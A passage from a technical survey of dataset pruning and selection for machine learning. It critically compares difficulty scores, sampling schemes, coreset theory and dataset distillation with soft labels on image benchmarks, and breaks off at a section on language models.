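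In tests by Zheng and colleagues, moderate coresets avoided the collapse but performed much like random subsets. With 10% of the data kept, they reached 81.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (79.0% for random subsets), 45.5% on CIFAR-100 (44.8%) and 52.2% on ImageNet (52.3%). With half of CIFAR-10 kept, they trailed random subsets by 0.8 points.

Another method, BWS, keeps a continuous window of the difficulty ranking and chooses where to place it. Wu and colleagues found that swapping some examples in the window for others outside it improved accuracy in distillation with 10% of the data kept. A sharp cut-off at each end of the window therefore seems to reduce accuracy, as it does for the usual rule of keeping the top of the ranking.

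### Changing the mix with the keep fraction

*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* pairs its DUAL score with a smoother way of adding easy examples. The chance of keeping an example is proportional to its DUAL score times a bell-like curve, a Beta distribution. The curve depends on the average probability that the probe gave to the example's true class during training, so easy examples lie near 1. Apart from a small adjustment, the centre of the curve is:

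centre = 1 − (1 − μ) × (1 − (1 − r)^c)

Here μ is the average probability for the examples with the highest DUAL scores, and c is a constant for each dataset. With μ = 0.25 and the CIFAR-10 value of c = 5.5, the centre is 0.27 when half the pool is kept and 0.67 when a tenth is kept. The method therefore favours fairly hard examples when the kept set is large and adds easy ones as it shrinks.

With 10% of the data kept, DUAL with Beta sampling beat both random selection and keeping the examples with the top DUAL scores. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.1% with Beta sampling, 83.7% with random selection and 55.0% with the top scores. On ImageNet, it was 60.0% with Beta sampling, 52.3% with random selection and 53.1% with the top scores.

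The advantage over random selection can depend on which network scores the examples. A ResNet-18 trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100 reached 54.5% accuracy when another ResNet-18 had scored the examples, but 46.0% when a VGG-16 had scored them, barely better than the 45.1% from random selection.

Wu and colleagues (2026) use a search algorithm to choose the shape of the Beta curve. They rank examples from hardest to easiest, draw subsets according to the current curve, and train a small linear classifier on the large network's features for each subset. They then adjust the curve towards shapes that lower the loss on held-out data. A flat curve is the same as random selection, so the search can choose random selection when the score doesn't help. They report that the method consistently beat other selection methods in distillation, and that small networks sometimes did better when trained on the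 pruned data than on all of it. The search replaces manual tuning but needs labelled held-out data.

### Choosing probabilities to minimise noise

Exact calibration gives all the discarded examples the same chance of selection. Lin, Liu and colleagues instead worked out the best probability for each example in *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning* (2023; journal version 2025). Their method, COPS, draws examples with these probabilities and weights each one by the inverse of its probability, which again removes the bias.

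The theory covers linear softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. The extra loss from training on m draws, instead of knowing the true model, is approximately:

extra loss ≈ (1 ÷ (m × n²)) × Σ (a² ÷ π)

The sum runs over the pool, π is an example's probability of selection on each draw, and a measures the example's importance. With two classes, a is the size of the prediction error times the model's uncertainty about that kind of input. This uncertainty is high where the pool has few similar examples. The sum is smallest when π is proportional to a.

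Suppose a pool has four examples with a = 1, 1, 1 and 5. With equal probabilities of 1/4, the sum is 4 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 25) = 112. With probabilities proportional to a, it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 5)² = 64. Random selection would therefore need 1.75 times as many draws to reach the same loss.

Computing the uncertainty exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Lin and colleagues trained ten probes on separate data and measured how much their raw outputs varied for each example. Applied directly to a ResNet-20, the method often did worse than random selection. In telling planes from cars with 600 pictures kept, it reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for random selection.

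The proposed explanation is that the model is wrong. The selection formula assumes that the labels follow the classifier's form everywhere, and it favours examples from sparse regions, where each one strongly influences the fit. If the labels there don't follow that form, selecting more of these examples does more damage to the fit.

One test of COPS used a pool of 201,000 points, including 1,000 in a sparse region where the labels were corrupted. In the worst case, the corruption lowered the chance of label 1 there from 88% to 27%. COPS beat random selection when the labels followed the model, but its advantage shrank as the corruption grew, and in the worst case it could do worse than random.

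Two other details may have contributed to the failure on images. To limit noise, Lin and colleagues cap the weights of examples with very low uncertainty, so the weights no longer fully cancel the preference for uncertain examples. The printed algorithm also omits a square root that the theorem requires. If their code omitted it too, the method would have favoured extreme examples even more.

Their remedy is to cap the selection score as well, so that very uncertain examples are no more likely to be kept than moderately uncertain ones. This makes the kept set much more like the pool. The capped version beat random selection on six image datasets and a set of film reviews.

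These comparisons don't count the data used for scoring. For CIFAR-10, the probes trained on 10,000 labelled pictures, and the final model then trained on 3,000 to 20,000 of the other 40,000. Anyone using the label-free version to save on labelling would still need at least 13,000 labels, so a fair baseline for the smallest subset would train on 13,000 random pictures instead of 3,000.

### How much of the gain comes from the score?

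The DUAL paper includes a useful test, because it also applies Beta sampling without any DUAL score:

| Dataset and share kept | Random | Top DUAL scores | Beta sampling, no score | Beta sampling with DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.3% | 82.0% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 83.7% | 55.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 45.1% | 34.4% | 51.8% | 54.5% |

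The score adds between 2.6 and 3.8 points over Beta sampling alone. Beta sampling alone barely improves on random selection on CIFAR-10, but it accounts for 6.7 of the 9.5 points gained on a tenth of CIFAR-100. The two effects can't be fully separated, because the Beta curve uses the probe's average predictions, which also measure difficulty.

DUAL is also not much better than older scores when they use the same sampling. When training on a tenth of CIFAR-10, this sampling raises EL2N's accuracy from 38.7% to 87.0%, within 0.1 points of DUAL's.

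The score seems to help more on ImageNet, where keeping the examples with the highest DUAL scores beat random selection by 0.6 to 2.2 points at every keep fraction. The figures for random selection and six earlier methods are within a tenth of a point of those in Zheng and colleagues' study, so they probably come from it. If so, this probably didn't favour DUAL, because full-data accuracy was slightly lower in the DUAL runs (73.1% against 73.5%).

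The training recipe can matter as much as the score. On a tenth of CIFAR-10, coverage-centric selection reached about 86% accuracy in both the study by Zheng and colleagues and the DUAL study. Random selection reached 79.0% in the first and 83.7% in the second, which used much smaller batches for small kept sets, so the lead over random selection fell from 7.0 points to 2.2. On CIFAR-100 the lead changed less, from 10.3 points to 9.1. The DUAL team also raised their accuracy on a tenth of CIFAR-100 from 54.5% to 59% by training for more steps with a tuned learning rate, a larger gain than the score provided.

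Some of the baselines are doubtful too. The DUAL paper's appendix describes an AUM baseline that removes the hardest examples, those with the smallest margins, whereas Zheng and colleagues keep them. With 70% of CIFAR-10 kept, AUM reached 90.6% accuracy in the DUAL study and 95.1% in Zheng and colleagues' earlier one. In the CIFAR-100 results, the rows for entropy and moderate coresets are identical, including the error bars, so at least one must be wrong.

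The gains look smaller when scoring time is included. DUAL needs 30 epochs of probe training on CIFAR, compared with 200 for a full run. With half of CIFAR-10, it reached 95.2% accuracy, almost the same as with the full dataset, and saved 35.5% of the total time. Okanovic and colleagues reached 95% in about half the time of a full run by using random subsets that they redrew during training.

Heavier pruning does worse by this measure. Scoring CIFAR-100 and then training on a tenth of it processes as many images as training on a random quarter for 200 epochs. The scored tenth reaches 54.5% accuracy, while even a random fifth reaches 59.2%.

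## When is it best to keep hard examples, easy ones or everything?

In the perceptron theory, it is better to keep hard examples when data are plentiful and easy ones when data are scarce. That theory assumes that every training label is correct. Other theories allow for wrong labels and for models that don't fit the data, and under those conditions training on a subset can give a lower error than training on the whole pool.

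### A labeller, a judge and the truth

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) describe pruning with three fixed linear classifiers, each with its own flat boundary:

- The *truth* determines the correct labels, including those of the test set.
- The *labeller* supplies the training labels, which may be wrong.
- The *judge* decides which training examples to keep.

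The student then trains on the kept set. The cosines of the three angles between the fixed classifiers affect how well it does. The cosine between labeller and truth measures label quality, the one between judge and truth measures selection quality, and the one between judge and labeller measures how often those two agree. A cosine of 1 means that two classifiers are identical. As in the perceptron theory, two classifiers at an angle of 9° disagree on 5% of examples (9 ÷ 180).

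The judge ignores labels and scores each example by its distance from the judge's own boundary, so examples near the boundary count as hard and distant ones as easy. The student is also linear and trains with squared loss, which pushes its output towards exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

Dohmatob and colleagues derive a formula for the student's test error when the numbers of examples and features are both large. In 15 simulated settings with 200 features, it was off by 1.8% on average, relative to the measured error. (Their appendix says that the student in these simulations used logistic regression, which doesn't match the squared loss in the theory.)

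### Good labels and poor labels

Their main theorem assumes a nearly perfect judge and unlimited data. For any fixed keep fraction, they state that it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labels are nearly perfect, and the easiest if the labels are poor.

The formula lets us check this numerically. The table shows the student's error with unlimited data when the labeller is 9° off and the judge is perfect, and when the labeller is perfect and the judge is 9° off.

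| Kept set | Labels 9° off, perfect judge | Perfect labels, judge 9° off |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, or a random half | 5.0% | 0% |
| Hardest half | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Easiest half | Almost 0% | 5.0% |

The first case supports the theorem's conclusion about poor labels. Nearly all of the labeller's mistakes are in the half of the pool closest to the true boundary, where one label in ten is wrong. A student trained on everything reproduces the labeller's 5% error, however much data it has. The easiest half contains almost no wrong labels, so a student trained on it recovers the true boundary. This works only because the judge is given the true boundary in advance.

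In the second case, the judge is right about almost every example in the easiest half, so these examples contain almost no evidence of where it is wrong, and the student copies its error. Keeping the hardest half works much better, consistent with the theorem, but keeping everything works better still.

The proof in the preprint of *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* doesn't settle this part of the theorem, because its main argument and the lemma it relies on contradict each other on which rule minimises a key ratio. If the labels and the judge are both perfect, every rule in the table reaches zero error with unlimited data, so any advantage of keeping hard examples must come from error falling faster when data are limited.

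### When a few hard examples beat the whole pool

That advantage can be large. Suppose the student has 200 weights, the pool has 5,000 examples, and both the labels and the judge are perfect. The formula gives an error of 4.9% for training on all 5,000 examples, 1.1% for the hardest 400 and 20.6% for a random 400.

The other 4,600 examples do harm because of the squared loss. Close to the boundary, labels change from −1 to +1 over a short distance, so the student fits a steep slope in the correct direction. Across the whole pool, the same change is spread over a much longer distance, so the slope is about 19 times shallower. Training on only 400 examples makes the errors in the other directions about four times larger, but the steeper slope more than makes up for this.

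The gain from discarding examples far from the boundary depends on the type of student. The student in the perceptron theory maximizes the gap between the classes, so it already ignores those examples and would gain little or nothing from discarding them.

Dohmatob and colleagues simulated four cases, with 100 or 5,000 examples and with perfect or poor labels. In each, they compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random subset of the same size. Keeping everything gave the lowest error in three of the four:

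| Pool | Perfect labels | Poor labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| 5,000 examples | Keep a small, hard subset | Keep everything |

The simulation didn't test keeping easy examples, so the bottom-right result shows only that hard examples are a poor choice when many labels are wrong. It doesn't conflict with the theorem's advice to keep easy ones. The paper also describes the judge incorrectly. For perfect labels, it gives the judge's cosines with the labeller and the truth as 0.5 and 1, but these should be equal because the labeller and the truth are then the same.

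The paper's appendix extends the theory to predicting numbers instead of classes. The error there depends on the selection rule only through the share of examples kept and their average squared distance from zero along the judge's direction. A rule that keeps the two extremes and discards the middle, the opposite of the moderate coresets in the previous section, can match the best possible rule. The theory allows other rules to do equally well if they match it on both quantities.

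### Checking the labels as well

In the second version of the theory, the judge also checks labels, keeping an example only if its label matches the judge's prediction and its difficulty is in the chosen range. The student has access to the list of examples that pass, but not to the judge's predictions.

With labels 9° off and a perfect judge, the check removes the 5% of examples with wrong labels. If the judge keeps only the hardest half, the check removes a tenth of that half, leaving 45% of the pool. Hard examples are then much safer to use, because the wrong labels were among them. The remaining set is correctly labelled but slightly skewed, since it excludes every example on which the labeller and the truth disagree.

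The check works only if the judge has information the labeller lacks. If both are the same model, their labels always match and no label fails the check.

Filters that use a second, trained model are already common for web data. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) analyses why this works when a trained "teacher" scores the quality of paired data, such as pictures with captions.

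### Tests on ImageNet

Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to interpret published results on mathematical reasoning in language models, and they also ran their own tests on ImageNet. They trained a vision transformer on part or all of the dataset, then used it to label images and pick out the easy or hard ones. They trained a student model on these machine-made labels.

When the first model had trained on 160,000 images, keeping easy examples worked better. When it had trained on all 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better, and the result came close to training on the true labels. The errors appear only as curves, on axes from 45% to 60% for the smaller dataset and from 30% to 55% for the larger one. The plots don't include a random subset of the same size, so we can't tell whether either choice beats random selection.

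The test also can't show whether the switch to easy examples happens because data are scarce, as in the perceptron theory, or because the labels are poor. A model trained on 160,000 images has less data and produces worse labels than one trained on 1.2 million.

The design of the test makes the second explanation harder to defend. The same model labelled the examples and judged which to keep, so its judgements were as poor as its labels, whereas the theorem supports keeping easy examples only when the judge is nearly perfect. In the linear theory, a student trained on unlimited data would copy the labeller whichever examples this judge kept, so scarce data would be the only reason to prefer easy ones. Using the weaker model to label all 1.2 million images would test label quality more fairly, because the student's pool would stay the same size.

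Dohmatob and colleagues also repeated the cycle several times, training each new model on labels made by the previous one. When they trained on all the data, accuracy fell from one round to the next, a problem known as model collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when they kept only hard examples that passed a validity check.

### Wrong labels at the top of the ranking

Errors in machine-made labels tend to fall near the labeller's decision boundary. Random labelling errors can fall anywhere, but they still get high hardness scores because a probe's prediction usually disagrees with a wrong label. Freese and Theunissen tested how label errors affect forgetting scores and EL2N on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and 10,000 artificial examples drawn from ten overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions.

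With clean labels, the scores beat random selection by about two points at most, and only at moderate pruning.

Freese and Theunissen then gave 30% of the training examples a wrong label. Accuracy now collapsed when they pruned by either score, because the wrongly labelled examples tended to rank as the hardest, so the pruner removed them last. The table shows how bad this would be if a score ranked every wrongly labelled example as harder than every correctly labelled one.

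| Share of pool kept | Wrong labels, random subset | Wrong labels, hardest kept | Wrong labels, easiest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 43% | 0% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Reversing the ranking to prune the hardest examples first fixed the problem. Accuracy rose at first as pruning removed mislabelled examples. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as an "oracle" that knew which labels were wrong, removed those examples first, and then pruned the clean ones at random. Since the oracle did not favour easy examples, the reversed ranking probably helped mainly by detecting label errors.

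The scores don't separate right from wrong labels perfectly. Among the mislabelled examples, those that had ranked as hardest before the labels changed tended to rank lower afterwards. This is probably because a probe is confident about a typical cat, so labelling it a dog produces a huge error. An ambiguous picture with the wrong label produces a smaller error, so it is easier to mistake for a hard example with the right label.

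This could matter more in practice, because people usually confuse similar classes, whereas the experiment chose wrong labels at random. Freese and Theunissen warn that artificial noise may make the results look too good, and they did not test a dataset as large as ImageNet.

Reversing the ranking to discard the hardest examples first is not always safe on clean data. One study found that it made little difference at moderate pruning, but in CIFAR-10 tests by Zheng and colleagues, discarding the hardest half was about five points worse than discarding a random half. Anyone pruning a dataset therefore needs some idea of how many labels are wrong before deciding whether to discard hard or easy examples. Checking a small random sample by hand would give an estimate.

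### When the model is wrong about the data

Wrong labels are one reason a subset can beat the full pool. Kolossov and colleagues give a more general condition, for models trained on far more examples than they have weights. If the labels follow the form the model assumes, and the model trains with the matching loss, no unweighted subset can beat the full dataset. If the labels don't follow that form, a subset sometimes can, and they prove that such cases exist for both linear and logistic regression.

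For example, suppose we estimate an average from n readings, of which 90% have a noise variance of 1 and 10% have a variance of 16. The plain average has an error variance of 2.5/n. Dropping the noisy 10% cuts this to 1.11/n, even though fewer readings are left. In this simple case, removing a few readings of one kind helps if their noise variance is more than twice the average noise variance of all the readings. That threshold is 5 here, well below 16.

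The plain average does badly because it gives every reading the same weight. With ideal weights, the full set has an error variance of 1.10/n, slightly lower than the subset's. The best weighting of all the data is never worse than a subset, since it can give any example a weight of zero. Pruning beats the full dataset only when ordinary training gives some examples too much weight. Squared loss on yes-or-no labels also weights examples poorly, which is consistent with the gain from hard examples in the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues.

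Kolossov and colleagues tested selection with a *surrogate*, a model that another set of labelled examples has already trained. It gives each unlabelled example a probability p of belonging to the first of two classes. The chance of keeping the example is then proportional to:

[p × (1 − p)]^α

A positive α favours uncertain examples, a negative α favours easy ones, and α = 0 gives random selection. With α = 0.5, an example with p = 0.5 is about 2.3 times as likely to be kept as one with p = 0.95, and with α = 2 it is 28 times as likely.

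In simulations where the labels followed the model, the best α depended on the number of examples per feature. With about 37 examples per feature, a well-chosen α gave almost the same error as the full pool with as little as 40% of the data. With only 2.3 per feature, favouring easy examples was generally better. This agrees with the perceptron theory, although the student is different.

Logistic regression assumes that labels become more certain further from the boundary. Other simulations violated this assumption. In one, 5% of labels were unexpected at every distance, and in another, labels far from the boundary were noisier than those near it. In these cases, training on a selected subset often beat training on everything, and favouring uncertain examples was often the best choice. A likely reason is that unexpected labels far from the boundary have a large effect on the fit, and favouring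 uncertain examples removes many of them.

### How good does the surrogate have to be?

The real-data test used street photographs taken from a car, and the task was to identify whether each showed another car. The pool had 34,345 images, and the surrogate models were trained on between 1,472 and 14,720 separate images. Favouring uncertain images could give better results than using the whole pool, even when only about 40% of it was kept.

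The extra labels used by the surrogate don't explain this. Keeping 40% of the pool takes about 13,700 labels, and the smallest surrogate needs another 1,472, for a total of 44% of the labels needed for the full pool. Selecting examples this way therefore reduces labelling costs, unlike using scores that need a fully labelled pool.

Below about 30%, the strength of the preference mattered much more. A mild preference for uncertain images (α = 0.5) did far better than a strong one (α = 2) or than keeping only the most uncertain ones. Favouring easy images was always worse than random selection in this test.

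Kolossov and colleagues found that the smallest surrogate worked as well as the largest with the full pool, and worked best when they cut the pool to 3,434 images. Their partial explanation is that a pruner should plan for the most uncertain labels that are still plausible given the surrogate's likely error, rather than take the surrogate's confidence at face value.

Suppose a surrogate model estimates the chance of a "yes" as 1% for one group of examples and 40% for another. In a simple version of the theory, each group's share of the kept set should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is that chance, so the first group should get about a fifth as many examples as the second. If the estimates could be off by ten percentage points, the calculation should use 11% and 50% instead, and the first group then gets about 63% as many examples as the second. The larger the possible error, the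 closer the best selection is to an even split between the groups.

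## What can no subset of the original examples achieve?

No subset can outperform the best possible use of the full pool, though a subset can outperform ordinary training on it. This limit applies to every score computed from the pool, and it determines how fast the pool must grow for error to fall exponentially with the size of the kept set.

### The ceiling

Suppose the pruner computes every score from the pool alone. Pruning turns the pool into a kept set, and training turns the kept set into a model. Together they form a single procedure that takes in the pool and returns a model, so they are one way of learning from the whole pool. The best way of learning from it must do at least as well. (Here "best" means the lowest error averaged over all the truths that might hold. For any single truth, a learner that ignored the data could be right by luck.)

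Suppose we estimate an average from 10,000 readings that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average of all 10,000 is typically off by σ ÷ √10,000, or 0.01σ, while the average of a random 100 is off by 0.1σ. A pruner can do much better by choosing 100 readings whose average is close to that of the full pool. If the two averages typically differ by 0.005σ, the error is about √(0.01² + 0.005²)σ, or 0.011σ. Even one reading can nearly match the full pool's accuracy, because the reading nearest the pool average is usually only about 0.0001σ away from it.

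However, no choice of subset reliably gets the error below 0.01σ, because the pool average is slightly too high or too low and nothing in the readings shows which.

### Halving the error means doubling the pool

In the perceptron theory, many different sets of weights classify the whole pool correctly, and no learner can tell which of them belongs to the teacher. Their typical disagreement with the teacher shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the pool. With C as a constant, a target error e therefore requires:

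C ÷ n ≤ e, so n ≥ C ÷ e

Each halving of the error doubles the smallest possible pool, even if it adds only a fixed number of examples to the kept set.

In the earlier example, a student with 200 weights had an error of 1% after training on 10,000 random examples, so C is about 100. If each further kept example provides 1 nat of information, halving the error takes about 139 more examples.

| Target error | Extra kept examples | Smallest pool |
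|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 461 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 921 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 1,382 | 10 million |

The best possible learner has a slightly smaller C than this student, which would lower every pool figure by the same proportion. Even if error falls exponentially with the size of the kept set, it falls at best as a power law in the size of the pool. Sorscher and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows from the argument above.

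The smaller the exponent, the more the pool has to grow for the same improvement. Halving the top-5 error on ImageNet (ν = 0.488) takes about 4.1 times as much data, and cutting the loss of a language model by 10% (exponent 0.066) takes about five times as much. These exponents come from ordinary training, so the figures are estimates and not strict limits.

### Two ways around it

The pool's limit doesn't apply when examples are selected using outside knowledge. For instance, someone who already knows the true value can pick 100 readings that average almost exactly that value. The perfect probe in the theory of Sorscher and colleagues also uses outside knowledge, which is why their exponential error curve can go below the limit.

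Real scores can also use outside knowledge. Moser and colleagues describe a shift towards embeddings from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from huge collections of other images. The ceiling is then set by the best possible use of the pool plus that other data, so part of any gain from such a score may come from the extra data and not from clever selection.

Pruning can also help when the usual learner uses the pool badly. In the earlier averaging example, dropping the noisiest tenth of the readings recovered nearly all the information that the plain average had wasted.

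Nobody knows how far ordinary training on ImageNet is from the best possible learner. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the error curve without changing its slope. If using the data better has the same effect, pruning that recovers wasted information would give a one-off gain and leave the slope unchanged.

### Coresets that work for every model

The ceiling limits how good a kept set can be, but a small one may not come close to it. Coreset theory studies when it does, and it sets a strict standard. A weighted set is a *(1 ± ε)-coreset* if, for every possible setting w of the model's weights:

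(1 − ε) × pool loss(w) ≤ coreset loss(w) ≤ (1 + ε) × pool loss(w)

A model that minimises the loss on such a set has a pool loss at most (1 + ε) ÷ (1 − ε) times the lowest possible. With ε = 0.1, its pool loss is at most 22% above the minimum.

Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, proved that no method can produce a small coreset for every dataset. Their proof uses points on an arc of a circle:

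1. Take n positions along the arc. Put a point with label 1 at some of them and leave the rest empty.
2. Summarise these points in a coreset.
3. Add one test point with label 0 just inside the arc, at any position.
4. If that position is empty, a straight line can separate the test point from all the others, so the lowest possible loss is essentially zero.
5. If it is occupied, the surrounding points hem the test point in, no line separates it, and the loss stays well above zero.

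To approximate the loss within any fixed factor, the coreset has to record whether each of the n positions is occupied, which takes n bits. Each stored point holds only about log n bits, so the coreset needs on the order of n ÷ log n points. This bound holds even with only two features, and even if the coreset may contain points that aren't in the original dataset. Munteanu and colleagues also cite a result by Tolochinsky and Feldman that a coreset made only of original examples must include the entire dataset in the worst case.

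The proof relies on a dataset in which every point matters, and it requires the loss to be accurate for every model. Pruning only has to produce one good model, so the result doesn't rule out effective pruning on real data.

### When a small coreset exists

Munteanu and colleagues also found a condition under which a small coreset does exist. It depends on a quantity called μ:

μ = the largest value, over all w, of (total of the positive margins) ÷ (total size of the negative margins)

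If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, it leaves no negative margins and μ is infinite. If the classes overlap and are similar in size, μ is small. In the one-input example from Ayed and Hayou, where 24.6% of points have the unlikely label, μ is about 4.7.

When μ is small, the pruner can draw examples at random, with higher probability for those that could influence the fit most, and weight each to cancel the bias. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the subset size sufficient for the guarantee was μ³d³/ε⁴ for d features in 2018, and Munteanu and Omlor reduced it to μd/ε² in 2024. The table applies the newer formula to the three datasets from the 2018 paper, with ε = 0.1.

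| Dataset | Examples | Features | Estimated μ | μd/ε² | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype (forest types) | 581,012 | 54 | 1.86 | 10,000 | 1.7% |
| Webb Spam (web pages) | 350,000 | 127 | 4.39 | 56,000 | 16% |
| KDD Cup '99 (network intrusions) | 494,021 | 41 | 35.18 | 144,000 | 29% |

Because the constants are missing, only the comparison between datasets is very informative. That comparison agrees with the 2018 experiments, which kept at most a sixteenth of each pool. On KDD Cup '99, the relative error in the loss stayed above 15% with uniform random sampling, while the weighted method reduced it to below 4%.

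The estimates of μ are uncertain. Dexter, Drineas and Khanna (2024), in *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss*, showed how to compute μ efficiently and found that earlier approximations could be far off. They also proved that, in the worst case, any summary of the data, whether or not it consists of examples, needs space of at least about d/ε² even when μ is small, and at least about μd when ε is fixed. These bounds leave little room to improve the newer formula.

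Random selection does much better when training includes a penalty on large weights. *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification* (Alishahi, Munteanu and colleagues, 2026) studies a penalty equal to the squared length of the weight vector divided by k, so a larger k means a weaker penalty. If no example is longer than a fixed bound, a uniform random sample of about k/ε² examples is enough for logistic regression, whatever the size of the pool or the number of features. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, requires about k²/ε². Lower bounds match these sample sizes up to logarithmic factors, so cleverer sampling could do little better in the worst case.

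This result does not help if the penalty weakens as the pool grows, so that k is proportional to n, because the required sample is then larger than the pool. For the ReLU loss with a squared penalty, Alishahi and colleagues prove that no sample smaller than the pool is enough in the worst case.

In *A Unified Approach to Coreset Learning*, Maalouf, Eini and colleagues (2021) consider worst-case guarantees usually impossible for deep networks. They instead require the coreset to match the loss averaged over a range of models. This requirement is much weaker, because a coreset could meet it by overstating the loss of half the models and understating the loss of the other half by the same amount. Their practical algorithm therefore measures the error for each model separately and minimises the average.

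### Inventing the examples

*Dataset distillation* creates a small set of synthetic examples instead of selecting examples from the pool. The aim is for a model trained on them to perform about as well as one trained on the full pool. In the averaging problem, one synthetic reading equal to the pool average is enough.

Chen, Huang and Weng prove in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression* that one synthetic example per class is necessary and sufficient to recover a linear model's weights exactly. Suppose training on the full pool gives a one-output linear model the weights (3, 4). One synthetic example with the input (0.12, 0.16) and the label 1 recovers them. The smallest weights that fit this example are (3, 4), because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1 and the input points in the same direction as the weights.

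The synthetic example in effect encodes the trained model. Creating it requires training on the full pool, and a model trained on it is only as good as the original model.

Results for more complex models vary. Kernel ridge regression is linear regression on a richer set of features computed from the input. *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020) reported an early experiment in which ten synthetic images could outperform hundreds or thousands of real ones. Chen and colleagues show that one example per class is still enough if every combination of feature values corresponds to some input. For typical nonlinear networks with fixed features, the number of examples needed can be as large as the number of features.

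*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) tested networks that learn their own features on a task with ten inputs, where the answer depends on a single direction. One synthetic point was enough for the first stage of training, but replacing it with a random real point gave much worse results.

Changing only the labels can work too. Chen and colleagues show that if the inputs are fixed, a linear model needs as many examples as there are input features, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Any 3,072 pictures will do, provided that none is a linear combination of the others and each is labeled with the full model's numerical output. *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar construction, starting from arbitrary inputs and solving for the labels,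 in the first proof that small distilled sets exist for a broad class of kernels. In both cases, the labels contain what the full model learned, so the choice of examples hardly matters.

### Soft labels on random pictures

A *soft label* is the list of class probabilities that a trained network, the teacher, assigns to a picture. It contains far more information than the class name. Many distillation methods for large datasets use soft labels, so it is hard to tell how much the synthetic pictures contribute.

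Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, put soft labels on random real images. With 50 ImageNet images per class, ordinary labels gave 20.4% accuracy and one soft label per image gave 47.9%. SRe2L, a leading method at the time, reached 46.8% with synthetic images and 300 soft labels per image, one for each altered copy. Random real images labelled the same way reached 54.3%.

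Synthetic images still helped on smaller datasets. Qin and colleagues say their soft-label baseline catches up as the number of images grows, but their own CIFAR-10 results don't fit this. With 50 images per class, the best distillation method led by 13 points (75.3% against 62.1%).

Later studies mostly support the main finding. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) compared randomly chosen images with methods that create images and then have a teacher model label them. With soft labels, the random images beat all of these methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on TinyImageNet or ImageWoof, a dataset of dog breeds.

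In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) also varied which real pictures they used. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet pictures per class, about 8% of the dataset.

| Kept set | Ordinary labels | One soft label each | Many soft labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real pictures | 40.9% | 55.7% | 62.9% |
| Hardest by EL2N | 12.8% | 52.4% | 62.1% |
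| Best difficulty range by EL2N | 47.2% | 56.1% | 63.3% |
| SRe2L (synthetic) | 14.9% | 37.3% | 61.4% |
| RDED (patches of real pictures) | 44.4% | 44.9% | 58.6% |
| Full dataset, same training compute, ordinary labels | 65.9% | 65.9% | 65.9% |

Accuracy on the three sets of whole real pictures differs by 34 points with ordinary labels, but by just over one point with many soft labels. The collapse of the hardest subset almost disappears, much as the linear theory would suggest. Dey and colleagues also measured how far the student's predictions were from the teacher's on each picture. The distances were tightly clustered, so most pictures contributed about equally to training.

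They go too far in concluding that accuracy no longer depends on the size or quality of the subset. With 10 pictures per class and many soft labels, graph cut reached 35.6% accuracy and random selection reached 28.8%. The benefit of soft labels also depends on the baseline. Random sets of 100 pictures per class with ordinary labels reached 40.9% in their study and 28.2% in the older study by Qin and colleagues, so one soft label per picture added 15 points in the newer study and 25 in the older one.

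Synthetic images have a clearer advantage with ordinary labels and small networks. On TinyImageNet with 10 images per class, the best distillation method reached 20.1% accuracy, against 6.9% for random images and 11.4% for k-center selection. With one soft label per image, the same method and random selection both reached 26.1%. Dey and colleagues found that this method's objective barely differed between good and bad subsets on a ResNet-18, so it is of little use for creating images for larger networks. On ImageNet with 100 images per class and ordinary labels, their best selection of real images slightly beat their best synthetic set.

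Soft labels reduce the number of images needed, but they may not save storage or total compute. Dey and colleagues found that with many soft labels, accuracy depended mainly on training compute, and training on the full dataset with ordinary labels still gave better accuracy for the same compute. The teacher usually has to train on the full pool first, so the ceiling still applies to its students. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) points out that soft labels often take up more storage than the images. For 100 ImageNet images per class, 300 soft labels per image come to 30 billion numbers, or 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the images take up about 11 gigabytes.

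## Do scores beat random selection for language models?

Hardness scores have mostly failed to beat random selection for language models, much as they did for heavily pruned image datasets. Scores based on other properties, such as text quality or similarity to a target task, have done better.

Developers choose data at two main stages, pretraining and instruction tuning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, it trains further on example requests and answers. Random pruning is a strong baseline in pretraining because the data-scaling exponents are so small.

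### Ranking web text by hardness

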